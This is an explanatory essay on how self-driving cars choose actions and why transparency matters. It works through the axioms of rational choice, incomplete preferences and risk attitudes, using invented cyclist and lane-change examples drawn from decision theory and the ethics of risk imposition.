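# How artificial agents make decisions, and why transparency matters: the case of self-driving cars

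## How a self-driving car decides, and what can be made visible

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers have worked on such cars for decades, but the public has been able to ride in them without a human driver only since about 2020. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, had covered 200 million autonomous miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Tesla started a robotaxi pilot in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with a safety driver in the passenger seat, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez's *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). At every moment of a trip, the car's software must choose one action out of many without knowing for certain what the people around it will do next. This raises the questions of how it should choose and who, outside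 the company that built it, should be able to find out how it chose.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, divides driving automation into six levels. Levels 0 to 2 are driver assistance, where the human is still driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, according to PAVE's educational handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the whole driving task. Levels 4 and 5 are driverless, because nobody in the car has to be ready to take over.

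According to NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, every car on sale in the United States still needs the driver's full attention. The driverless cars operating there therefore belong to fleets such as Waymo's.

### Agents and decision procedures

An artificial agent is a machine or program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it without waiting for a person to approve each act. The term implies nothing about consciousness. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which presents a draft standard on transparency from the engineering association IEEE, similarly defines an "autonomous system" as one that can itself make decisions in response to some input, with more or less human intervention. This definition is wide enough to include the paper's worked examples, a robot teddy bear and a robot vacuum cleaner.

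An agent's decision procedure turns its information into a choice of action. Programmers may write it by hand, or the agent may learn it in training. It can be a list of ranked rules, a neural network trained on recordings of human drivers, or a formula that scores each option, for instance by expected utility (the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability). One car may combine several of these.

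The draft standard covers loan-recommendation software as well as cars, and much public debate about automated decisions focuses on cases like loans. Driving differs from these cases in ways that matter for transparency. When a bank's software refuses a loan, it makes one decision about one applicant, based on a file that stays the same. A reviewer can run the file again later, raise the stated income a little and see whether the answer changes. If the refusal was wrong, the bank can reverse it.

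A self-driving car makes decisions many times a second, and each action changes what its sensors pick up next, so small errors can build on each other. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), when a system that imitates human drivers strays from what a human would have done, it meets situations that are rare in its training data, and its errors compound until the car leaves the route or hits something. The outcome can't be undone. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that physical AI has no button for reloading the page.

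Unlike the applicant, who asked the bank for a loan, the pedestrians and cyclists whom a self-driving car puts at risk never asked it for anything. The car is also technically different from the systems that most research on explainable AI deals with. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) observes that most of this research covers a single neural network or even single neurons, and that only a handful of studies try to explain a whole goal-directed system with many interacting parts, such as a car.

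### A car behind a cyclist

For example, a self-driving car might come up behind a cyclist on a road with a solid centre line, which drivers normally may not cross. The car has three options.

| Option | What the car does | Delay | Chance of an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follows the cyclist | 30 seconds | 1 in 10 million |
| B | Squeezes past, leaving a gap of 0.8 m | None | 20 in 10 million |
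| C | Crosses the line and leaves a gap of 1.5 m | 2 seconds | 4 in 10 million |

The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A real car would have a continuous range of paths and speeds to choose from, and it would have to estimate the risks itself from imperfect information. The case is useful because the car must weigh time, risk and a traffic rule against each other in a situation that drivers meet every day.

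### From sensing to control

For more than two decades, engineers mostly built driving software as a chain of separate modules. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe the classical version, in which cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A localisation step combines these data with a stored map to work out exactly where the car is. Perception then turns the data into a list of things around the car, such as a lane boundary or a cyclist with a given position and speed. Prediction forecasts where each road user will go over the next several seconds. The planner uses all this to produce a path and speed for the car, and control converts these into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

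In the cyclist case, the planner chooses between A, B and C, but its choice depends on the output of perception and prediction. If perception misses the cyclist, the planner will choose a path as if the road were empty. If the car predicts that the cyclist will ride straight despite a pothole ahead, the 0.8 m gap will look safer than it is. A bad pass may therefore result from an error in perception or prediction, before the planner chose to pass.

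The modular design makes such faults easier to trace. The perception module passes a list of objects to the prediction module, and an engineer can check whether the cyclist was on it. The team can then repair or replace one module and leave the rest alone. A module may itself contain machine learning, but the information passed between modules is in a form that people chose and can read.

The design also has weaknesses. Hand-written rules cannot cover every case because the space of possible traffic situations is practically unbounded, and engineers can spend years adding provisions for rare ones. Guan and colleagues point to a second weakness, in how the modules connect. A team may tune perception to score well on detecting objects, although that score is only loosely related to good driving, and the summary that one module passes to the next omits information from the original images. For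 example, the summary may include a cyclist's position and speed but not the fact that she has just glanced over her shoulder.

### How an end-to-end system merges the steps

An end-to-end system is meant to address both problems. One trained network maps sensor data to a path, with no hand-written planner in between. During training, the software compares the network's output with the driving its developers want, then adjusts every part of the network at once to reduce the difference, including the first layers that process the image. No team has to decide in advance what information perception should pass on. In principle, the network learns whatever internal summary of the scene serves driving best, including details such as someone's glance over the shoulder.

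Tesla took this approach in 2024 with version 12 of its "Full Self-Driving" software. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, a single neural network replaced the whole chain from camera to actuator, including thousands of lines of rule-based code. When private owners use the software, it is still driver assistance, and the owner is responsible for supervising it.

Early end-to-end systems turned images into steering with no intermediate steps that a person could inspect. Guan and colleagues find that many influential recent systems keep structured layers in the middle, such as a bird's-eye view of the scene or a grid that marks which patches of road are occupied. UniAD, a research system they treat as a turning point, still detects, tracks, maps and predicts, but its designers organised all these tasks around the final plan. Engineers can often display these intermediate layers on a screen.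 It is harder to establish whether the chosen path depended on what the screen shows, because in a learned system information can also reach the path by routes that the display leaves out.

Companies disagree about how far to rely on single end-to-end systems. Thirumalai told Axios that competitors' growing reliance on them introduces risks, but he speaks for a rival, so his remark is weak evidence on its own. The contrast is also less sharp than it sounds. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a set of slides by the company's head of machine-learning platform, shows one large model that takes in camera, lidar and radar data and produces driving actions and predictions about other road users. Unlike a bare camera-to-steering network, it also produces intermediate results, including identified objects. To understand a car's decision, it is therefore useful to know which intermediate results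 exist and who can access them, neither of which is clear from the label "end-to-end".

### What "transparency" can mean

Transparency appears in 73 of the 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI covered by a survey that Winfield and colleagues cite, more than any other principle. But people disagree about its meaning. Broadly, transparency means that a stated group of people can get information about how a decision was or will be made. That information may be a published design, a procedure that someone can inspect, an explanation of one decision, or a stored record, and a company can provide any of these while withholding the others.

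Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, posted in December 2025, describes one component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data for rapid reactions and another, trained using Google's Gemini model, for scenes that need more reasoning. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, reported the post as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. A published design like this shows the main parts of the system and how they fit together, but it is not detailed enough to determine whether the car would choose A, B or C behind a cyclist.

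To answer that, an outsider would need the procedure itself: the source code, the trained network, and the objective function (the formula that engineers build or train the agent to maximise). The draft IEEE standard, which the association has since ratified according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), grades this kind of access for safety certifiers. At the lowest level, they see documents on how the maker checked the system. Higher levels may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the checks, and for learning systems also details of where the training data came from. An inspector might find the line in a hand-written planner that weighs a second of delay against a risk of injury, but a trained network may have no such line, in which case the inspector's best option is to test it on thousands of simulated cyclists. Among the difficulties they met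 in drafting the standard, Winfield and colleagues list the question of whether such a network is transparent if anyone may examine every part of it but nobody understands its behaviour as a whole.

An explanation is narrower. Omeiza and colleagues define it as intelligible information that gives a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome. They sort requests for explanation by the type of question asked. In the cyclist case, someone might ask why the car stayed behind, why it did not cross the line, or what it would have done if the line had been broken. The draft standard includes functions that answer such questions among its higher levels for ordinary users, and in 2021 its drafters considered them beyond the state of the art in robotics. Some cars now use driving VLAs (vision-language-action models), which take in camera images, write text about the scene and output a path. This text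 can be fluent without being a faithful explanation, meaning one that names what actually produced the decision.

The stored record is the counterpart of an aircraft's flight recorder. For accident investigators the draft standard has five cumulative levels, and they show how much the word "record" can cover:

1. a device that captures the situation around the machine before and during an accident;
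2. a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the outputs to the motors and brakes;
3. the same log in an open or industry-standard format, with high-level decisions added;
4. the reasons for those decisions;
5. tools that help investigators to visualise the log.

Suppose the car chose B and the cyclist fell. A level 2 log would record the gap and when the car began to pass, but not whether the software had considered C. A level 4 log would contain a reason, but that reason is an explanation and has the weaknesses of explanations. Members of the drafting group worried that a system which interprets events as well as logging them can introduce its own errors or bias.

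### Who wants to know

Engineers want full technical detail of both the procedure and the record so they can find and repair faults. A passenger whose car has spent half a minute behind a bicycle wants a short reason in plain words. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) draws the same contrast between lay users and engineers, and also includes car company executives among the interested parties. Regulators need to judge a car before it causes harm, so the design and access to the procedure are most useful to them. What the law entitles them to is a separate question.

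Crash investigators depend on recorded data. The US National Transportation Safety Board has examined many crashes of partially automated cars, and according to its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*, updated in April 2026, inconsistent data collection still hinders these investigations.

People harmed by a self-driving car are easy to overlook. Winfield and colleagues name five groups of stakeholders (users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with expert witnesses), while Omeiza and colleagues name three (end users, technical staff, and regulators with insurers). Neither list includes injured people as a separate group. They appear only as pedestrians or bystanders before the crash, or through a lawyer after it. Yet they may have the strongest claim to an explanation and the least means of getting one. Omeiza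 and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with the "Molly problem", a story from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. An empty self-driving car hits a girl who is crossing the road alone, and nobody sees it happen. Any information about the car's decision has to come from the car or its maker. For such cases, *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes that the car store a history of explanations alongside its actions.

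Information that helps one group can harm another. The log that would help Molly's family also shows where and when the car's passengers travel, and publishing how a system works can help people who want to attack it.

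## What the axioms of rational choice require of a machine

To choose between A, B and C, the car has to weigh seconds of delay against chances of an injury, which have no common unit. The usual approach in artificial intelligence is to supply one. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's widely used AI textbook defines a rational agent as one that always selects the action expected to maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and its built-in knowledge. The course notes *FAIKR Intelligent Agents*, which follow the textbook, add that machines have no desires of their own, so the measure exists at first only in the mind of the designer or the users. By this definition, whether a choice is rational depends on what the agent could know at the time, so a car that leaves a cyclist plenty of room has still decided rationally if a branch falls on her.

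This definition assumes that a score exists. Decision theorists, who study the reasoning behind choices, ask when a single numerical scale can capture everything an agent cares about. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave what is still the standard answer. They assumed only that an agent compares options two at a time, and showed that if its comparisons meet four conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. People who accept this answer therefore see maximising expected utility as a consequence of consistency, and think that an agent that does not do so has ranked some of its options inconsistently.

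### The four axioms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* states the conditions, known as axioms, in terms of lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with their probabilities. Squeezing past the cyclist, for example, is a lottery with a 20 in 10 million chance of an injury and a clear road otherwise.

Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. A car that satisfies it can rank waiting 30 seconds behind the cyclist against crossing the solid line. It can also rank any other pair of options it might face, even ones as different as delaying a passenger by a minute and scratching a parked van.

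Transitivity requires that if the car ranks following at least as high as crossing the line, and crossing the line at least as high as squeezing past, it also ranks following at least as high as squeezing past.

The continuity axiom concerns trade-offs between good, middling and bad outcomes. Suppose the car prefers no delay to a 30-second delay, and prefers the delay to injuring the cyclist. Continuity then implies that some gamble between no delay and an injury is exactly as good as the certain delay, so some chance of injury is small enough to be worth taking to save 30 seconds. Many people find this repugnant when they hear it stated, but the Stanford Encyclopedia replies that people who would never stake their lives for $10 will still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Similarly, a car that accepted no added risk of injury to save time would never start a trip.

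Independence means that what two options have in common should not affect which is better. Suppose the car prefers crossing the line to squeezing past the cyclist. If there is then a one in ten chance that she will turn into a driveway before the car reaches her, whichever plan it has made, it should still prefer the plan to cross.

People often break this last axiom, as the French economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version of his example, a person chooses between a certain $2,400 and a draw from 100 tickets, of which one pays nothing, 33 pay $2,500 and 66 pay $2,400. Many take the certain sum. When those 66 tickets pay nothing under both options, many of the same people prefer the chance of $2,500. Within each choice, the 66 tickets pay the same whichever option the person takes, so by independence they should not affect the preference. Whether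 this pattern is a mistake or a reasonable attitude to risk is still disputed.

### From preferences to numbers

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if some function u gives each outcome a number such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. For a lottery with outcomes o1, o2 and so on, and probabilities p1, p2 and so on, this is

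EU = p1 × u(o1) + p2 × u(o2) + …

The proof also provides a method for finding the utilities, which *Preferences and Utility* explains in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. The method assigns a utility of 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, it finds the gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent considers exactly as good. The chance of getting the best outcome in that gamble is the intermediate outcome's utility.

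In the cyclist case, the best outcome is passing at once with nobody hurt, which has a utility of 1, and the worst is an injury, which has a utility of 0. Suppose the designers decide that a guaranteed delay of 30 seconds is as bad as a 3 in 10 million chance of injuring the cyclist. The delay then has a utility of 0.9999997. If each second counts the same, a 2-second delay is as bad as a 0.2 in 10 million chance of injury.

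With these figures, we can replace each delay with an equivalent chance of injury and add the real chance to it. The total is 3 + 1 = 4 in 10 million for following the cyclist, 0.2 + 4 = 4.2 for crossing the line, and 0 + 20 = 20 for squeezing past, so the car should follow. The axioms justify each step. Independence lets us replace an outcome with an equally good gamble. Once every option is a gamble between the same best and worst outcomes, the axioms require choosing the one with the smallest chance of the worst. That option also has the highest expected utility.

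The utilities are unique only up to a positive linear transformation. The designers could multiply every utility by 50 and add 7, and the car would make the same choices, just as a room is equally warm in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The utilities therefore don't measure how bad an injury is in absolute terms, but the preferences do fix the ratios between differences in utility. With the figures above, the difference between no delay and an injury is about 3.3 million times the difference between no delay and a 30-second delay.

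Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but nobody provides them on a road. The statistician Leonard Savage removed this assumption in 1954. His theorem starts from preferences over acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, for instance on whether the cyclist swerves. If the preferences satisfy his somewhat longer list of axioms, they determine both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities. An agent that would rather stake a prize on one event than on another reveals that it thinks the first more likely. However, the theorem requires the agent to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that nobody could perform, such as one that injures the cyclist whatever she and the car do.

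### Solving the cyclist example

It is easier to work with costs in seconds than with utilities that begin with six nines. Let H be the number of seconds of delay that the designers consider as bad as one injury. The expected cost of an option is its delay plus its chance of an injury multiplied by H:

- A, following: 30 + H × 1/10,000,000
- B, squeezing past: H × 20/10,000,000
- C, crossing the line: 2 + H × 4/10,000,000

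The car should pick the option with the lowest expected loss. B has a lower expected loss than C if the added risk of 16 in 10 million, multiplied by H, is less than 2 seconds, which means H must be below 1.25 million seconds. C has a lower expected loss than A if the added risk of 3 in 10 million, multiplied by H, is less than 28 seconds, which means H must be below about 93 million seconds. The car therefore squeezes past if an injury counts for less than about two weeks of delay, crosses the line if it counts for between two weeks and about three years, and stays behind the cyclist if it counts for more.

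| H (seconds) | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30.1 | 2 | 2.4 | B |
| 10 million | 31 | 20 | 6 | C |
| 100 million | 40 | 200 | 42 | A |

All three cars satisfy the axioms. So does a car with H at 100,000 seconds, which would value a cyclist's injury at little more than a day of its passenger's time. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* states that rationality imposes no conditions on what the utility function looks like. A designer may count the thirtieth second of delay as worse than the first, and may also count crossing the solid line as bad in itself. If crossing counts as much as 10 seconds of delay, C is the best choice for a narrower range of H. If it counts as much as more than about 23 seconds, C is never the best choice.

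The axioms require a car's choices to be consistent with one another. A car that stays behind the cyclist must have an H above 93 million. Suppose the same car, at the next junction, accepts an extra 10 in 10 million chance of an injury to save 5 seconds. That choice implies an H below 5 million. No single value fits both choices, so the car is inconsistent unless the injuries differ in severity or something else matters at the junction. An auditor could find this inconsistency without deciding what H should be.

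The theorem also covers only one agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia stresses that such utilities can't be compared between people, since two people can have identical preferences over every lottery while one cares far more about the outcomes. Yet H weighs one person's time against another person's physical safety. Someone has to decide how much weight each gets, and on whose behalf, before the calculation can start.

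### Why cycles are costly

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent and together leave it worse off. Suppose a fleet's dispatch software compares routes two at a time. It ignores differences in injury risk of up to 3 in 10 million and takes the faster route, but if the difference is larger, it takes the safer one. This sounds sensible. It has three routes to choose from:

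| Route | Time | Chance of an injury |
|---|---|---|
| North | 30 minutes | 1 in 10 million |
| Middle | 20 minutes | 4 in 10 million |
| South | 10 minutes | 7 in 10 million |

The software prefers Middle to North and South to Middle, because each change saves ten minutes and it ignores the added risk. It also prefers North to South, because the difference in risk between them, 6 in 10 million, is large enough for it to count. Suppose a road operator sells reserved slots, and the software pays $1 for any change it prefers. Starting with a slot on North, it pays $1 to switch to Middle, $1 to switch to South and $1 to return to North. It then has its original slot and $3 less. A hundred rounds would cost it $300, even though it preferred every change it paid for.

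An agent that gives each route a single number can't be exploited this way, because a cycle would require North's number to be higher than itself. A car on the road is unlikely to meet such a trader, but cyclic preferences cause problems even without one. When all three routes are available, none is the best, because each ranks below another. For the same reason, a planner that reconsiders many times a second could keep switching between manoeuvres.

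### Whether every pair must have a ranking

The case for completeness is weaker. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defends it on the grounds that an agent must act, and by acting at least implicitly prefers one outcome to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this works if preferences are only dispositions to choose. If they are instead judgements about which option is better, many philosophers deny that rationality requires a judgement about every pair. The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, a remark quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026).

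Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield illustrate this with an example in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Your mother is in the path of a flood and your father in the path of an avalanche, and you can save only one. You have no preference. Then you remember that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims. If you had been indifferent, this small benefit would make you prefer to save your father, but most people would still have no preference.

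An engineering team can be in a similar position if its members agree that H lies between 20 million and 200 million seconds but can't agree on anything more exact. Suppose they let the car prefer one option to another only if every value in the range supports it. Squeezing past then loses to both alternatives. The car has no preference between following and crossing, because values below 93 million favour crossing and values above it favour following. If following delayed the car by 29 seconds instead of 30, the dividing line would move to 90 million, and the car would still have no preference. No single utility function can represent this, because it would have to give following and crossing equal utility, and a one-second improvement would then break the tie. A family of utility functions can represent it, with one function for each value of H in the range. A partial ranking of driving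 rules produces the same kind of gap in the car's preferences.

Such a gap seems to expose the car to a loss. While following the cyclist, the car has no preference between staying behind and crossing the line, so it may begin to pull out. A moment later, it has no preference between completing the pass and dropping back, so it may drop back, which would now bring the total delay to 35 seconds. It would then have a delay of 35 seconds when it could have had 30 at the same risk.

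Writers on AI safety have long cited "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to end up with something worse by its own standards. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no such theorem exists and reviews the usual candidates. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage give the conditions under which a utility function represents an agent's preferences, but they do not concern losses. "Dutch book" arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, assumes completeness. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published a money pump for each of the four axioms, but money pumps rest on assumptions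 about how the agent behaves, and his pumps for the three axioms other than completeness also assume completeness.

Thornley then offers a rule that would protect an agent with gaps: it never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. The car turned down a 30-second delay when it pulled out. Dropping back now would mean a 35-second delay, which it considers worse, so the rule forbids that and the car completes the pass. The rule never forces the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and that it knows which choices are coming and can reason backwards from them. The agent also needs a record of what it has turned down, which a planner that starts afresh several times a second does not have.

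John Wentworth once agreed that agents with gaps in their preferences could avoid exploitation. *Why Not Subagents?*, which he wrote with David Lorell, explains why he changed his mind, using the example of two people who share a pizza and can each veto a swap. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John would refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David would refuse to swap anchovy for pepperoni. So they can be stuck with mushroom, even though swapping it for anchovy and then for pepperoni would leave both better off.

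The two can fix this by signing a contract before any offers arrive. With some probability John gives up his veto on swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and with some probability David gives up his on swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. They set the probabilities so that they expect to end up with anchovy as often as before. The only net effect is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni pizzas. After the contract, the pair have a complete ranking. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with gaps of this kind have an incentive to fill them, and will tend to become utility maximisers.

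The argument assumes that the pair accept an offer only if both prefer it to what they have now, without looking ahead. If they knew that pepperoni was coming, they could accept anchovy first without any contract. Wentworth and Lorell list this short-sightedness among the argument's problems, along with the possibility that the two people expect different offers, and they call the argument a sketch for others to make rigorous. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supplies formal results for the other side. An agent that looks ahead, and breaks ties by excluding plans that were worse than an earlier alternative, never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. The gaps in its preferences also don't gradually close as it makes choices, as long as no new options appear. If new options do appear, the gaps can close only up to a limit.

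So Thornley is right that the theorems don't force an agent to have complete preferences. But it is less clear how an agent with incomplete preferences should decide under uncertainty, as a car always must. Bales and colleagues propose as a minimum that an action is permissible if, in every state of the world, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. Even this modest principle conflicts with a leading proposal by the philosopher Caspar Hare, which appeals to the different ways of filling the gaps in an agent's preferences. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) presents another puzzle about choice under uncertainty and asks whether it shows that rationality requires completeness after all.

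Engineers often settle the question before the car drives anywhere. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a designer or a training process may fill the gaps, and this is how a company builds a car with a single cost function. A team that could only agree on a range for H has to enter one number, so the car acts on a more precise value than its makers could agree on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises the same objection to the data that developers use to align AI systems with human values. People who compare two answers for this purpose generally have to pick one and can't say that the two are not comparable.

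### Acting as if, and computing

A hand-written planner may calculate the costs in the cyclist table, with H as a number in its code. But the representation theorem requires only that some utility function fits the agent's preferences, not that the agent calculates such costs. *FAIKR Intelligent Agents* makes the same distinction for performance measures, which are explicitly represented in some agents and entirely implicit in others.

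*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of language models on the four axioms of rational choice and counted how many of their decisions complied. Models that reason in writing before they answer complied more often than models that don't. The researchers then offered one of the reasoning models, Qwen3-4B, many choices between a sure sum and a gamble. It switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value overtook the sure sum, and the utility curve that best fitted its choices was close to a straight line. The researchers inferred this curve from the model's answers, not from its internal workings, and it held only under the conditions of the test. When the prompt was meant to induce fear, the model almost stopped gambling.

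An outside tester could fit a value of H to an end-to-end driving system in the same way. In a simulator, the tester would shorten the delay behind the cyclist until the car switched from crossing the line to following. If it switched at 20 seconds, 18 extra seconds were worth a reduction in risk of 3 in 10 million, which gives an H of 60 million. The tester could then make crossing slower until the car preferred to squeeze past. With the same H, this should happen at 96 seconds. If it happened at 16, the implied H would be only 10 million, and no utility function based on delay and injury alone would fit the car. If the tester may describe outcomes in enough detail, some utility function always fits, such as one that gives 1 to exactly what the car did and 0 to everything else. The claim that a car maximises utility therefore can't be tested until someone has defined what counts as an outcome.

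An injured cyclist could not tell from even a perfect fit whether the designers gave her safety little weight or the software misjudged the danger. H and the estimated chance of an injury affect the car's choices only through their product. A car that estimates every risk correctly and has an H of 1 million therefore makes the same choices in this example as a car that has an H of 100 million and underestimates every risk by a factor of 100, and both squeeze past. Savage's theorem could separate the two cases in principle, but only with preferences over bets that no car on a road ever faces. Investigators would need the risk estimate the car used, and an end-to-end system may never have produced one in a form that anyone can read.

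## How a car should weigh risk, and on whose behalf

The axioms don't determine how heavily designers should weigh a chance of injury against a second of delay, or whose judgement they should follow. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) argues that how cautious a self-driving car should be depends partly on whose judgement its designers should follow.

A car cannot bear moral responsibility, so it acts as what Thoma calls a moral proxy, deciding on behalf of some human or group. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear who that is. The car might stand in for the individual who would otherwise have faced the decision, such as its owner, or for people who control how thousands of cars behave, such as its designers or a regulator. An individual can reasonably be cautious in some cases where a designer can't, so the same car can't always serve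 both.

### Two meanings of utility

A risk-averse person gives up some expected gain for a safer option. For example, she may take a guaranteed £100 over a 50% chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. Expected utility theory can allow for this if each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. Thoma's talk *Risk imposition by artificial agents* uses the square root of the amount of money as its utility. The guaranteed £100 then has a utility of 10, and the gamble has an expected utility of 8.66.

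What this explains depends on what utility is. On one reading, utility measures how valuable an outcome is, or how far it achieves the agent's goals. The square root then means that the person gets less good out of each further pound, and someone who valued every pound equally would have to take the gamble. On the other reading, utility only summarises preferences, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, and the square root just reflects her caution. The second reading leaves room for pure risk aversion, which is caution about value itself, beyond what the falling value of each extra unit can explain.

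Engineers normally work with the first reading. They treat the machine's objective function, the score it maximises on average, as its utility. This makes the machine risk neutral, so it is indifferent between a certain score of 1 and a 50% chance of 2. Thoma observes that people who work on artificial agents seldom acknowledge that this is a choice.

### One lane change

In Thoma's main driving example, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Another car, with two people in it, is coming up from behind in the right lane. The passenger in the self-driving car is safe whatever that car does.

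| Option | Chance of a fatal collision | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.3% | 1 | 0.003 |
| Change lanes | 0.1% | 2 | 0.002 |

If every life counts the same, a risk-neutral car changes lanes. Thoma thinks that many people would stay in lane even after reflection, to rule out killing two, and that this is neither irrational nor immoral. She makes a similar claim about a rescue centre that can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person if it goes to the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. A risk-neutral centre would choose the second accident, even if the chance were only 34%.

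These arguments appeal to intuitions that a reader may not share. The person at the roadside might well object that staying in lane exposes her to three times the risk that either occupant of the other car would face if the car left its lane. But a driver who stays need not break any axiom. If the driver's utility function counts two deaths as more than three times as bad as one, staying has the higher expected utility. On the first reading of utility, the driver would then have to believe that the second death is worse than the first, which is hard to reconcile with valuing all lives equally.

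The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed an alternative that keeps utility as a measure of value and handles caution separately. As *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (2019) explains, her theory adds a risk function r to the agent's probabilities and utilities. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one, the agent maximises

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

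If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility. For a cautious agent, r(p) is below p, so the chance of doing better counts for less. Unlike expected utility theory, this theory can accommodate the common choices in Allais's example. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* defends it only as a better way to describe and interpret what real people do, while Buchak also defends it as an account of rational choice.

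The car's choice depends on the shape of r. Suppose r(p) = p² and each life counts as 1. The 50% chance of saving three is then worth 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, less than the certain rescue, so the team goes to the first accident. But on the dual carriageway, staying scores about −0.006 and changing lanes about −0.004, so the car still changes lanes. It stays only if r falls steeply just below certainty, as r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) does. Staying then scores −0.055 and changing lanes −0.063.

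However, this function treats a one-in-a-million chance of disaster as if it were one in a thousand. In the cyclist example, the car that valued an injury at only 1 million seconds of delay squeezed past, but with this risk function it would stay behind the cyclist. Designers who wanted to copy people's caution in rare emergencies would therefore have to check what the same function did on an ordinary road.

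### The same choice 100,000 times

A designer's decision applies to every car that runs the software. Thoma supposes that the scene on the dual carriageway occurs 100,000 times, that the cars act the same way each time, and that the outcomes are independent. The expected number of deaths is then 300 if the cars always stay in lane and 200 if they always change lanes.

Luck matters little on this scale. When the cars always stay in lane, the number of deaths has a standard deviation of about 17, so a total under 250 would be almost three standard deviations below the average. The chance of that is about 0.14%, slightly above Thoma's figure of under 0.1%. When they always change lanes, the chance of more than 250 deaths is about 0.7%, as she says. If one fleet always stayed in lane and another always changed lanes, the chance that the second killed more people would be roughly 1 in 10,000.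 A designer who chose to stay in lane would almost certainly cause more deaths, and Thoma considers that choice unreasonably cautious.

The result depends on how many times the scene occurs. If each fleet met it only 1,000 times, the fleet that changed lanes would still kill more people about 27% of the time. A small company with a few hundred cars may therefore be in a position closer to a single driver's than to that of the designer in Thoma's example.

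A driver will probably face such a scene at most once in her life, so she can't count on good and bad outcomes averaging out. Thoma accepts that people who face a risky choice very often may also have reason to be risk neutral about it. But even an everyday manoeuvre may not give a driver that reason if the harm is rare enough. With the invented risk of 4 in 10 million for crossing the line, a driver who passed 20,000 cyclists this way would have less than a 1% chance of ever injuring one, while a fleet that did it 200 million times would cause 80 injuries on average.

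The economist Paul Samuelson discussed a similar pattern in 1963, in which a person refuses a single favourable bet but accepts a long series of them. Thoma notes that it is common but hard to reconcile with expected utility theory on either reading. With the car, nobody needs to be inconsistent, because the driver faces one choice, the designer faces 100,000, and each can have a reasonable preference about the choices they face.

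### What this does to shared responsibility

Many writers on AI ethics hold that designers, owners and users share responsibility for what an artificial agent does. Thoma thinks her argument gives reason to doubt this view, because it seems unfair to blame people for a choice that makes sense only from someone else's position. If designers make the cars stay in lane out of respect for drivers' caution, they will be held responsible for about 100 deaths they could have prevented. If they make the cars change lanes, an owner may be held responsible for a crash that killed two people, after a manoeuvre she would have rejected.

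The difficulty remains even if the parties negotiate, because they have to agree whether they are discussing one scene or 100,000 before they can bargain over what the car should do.

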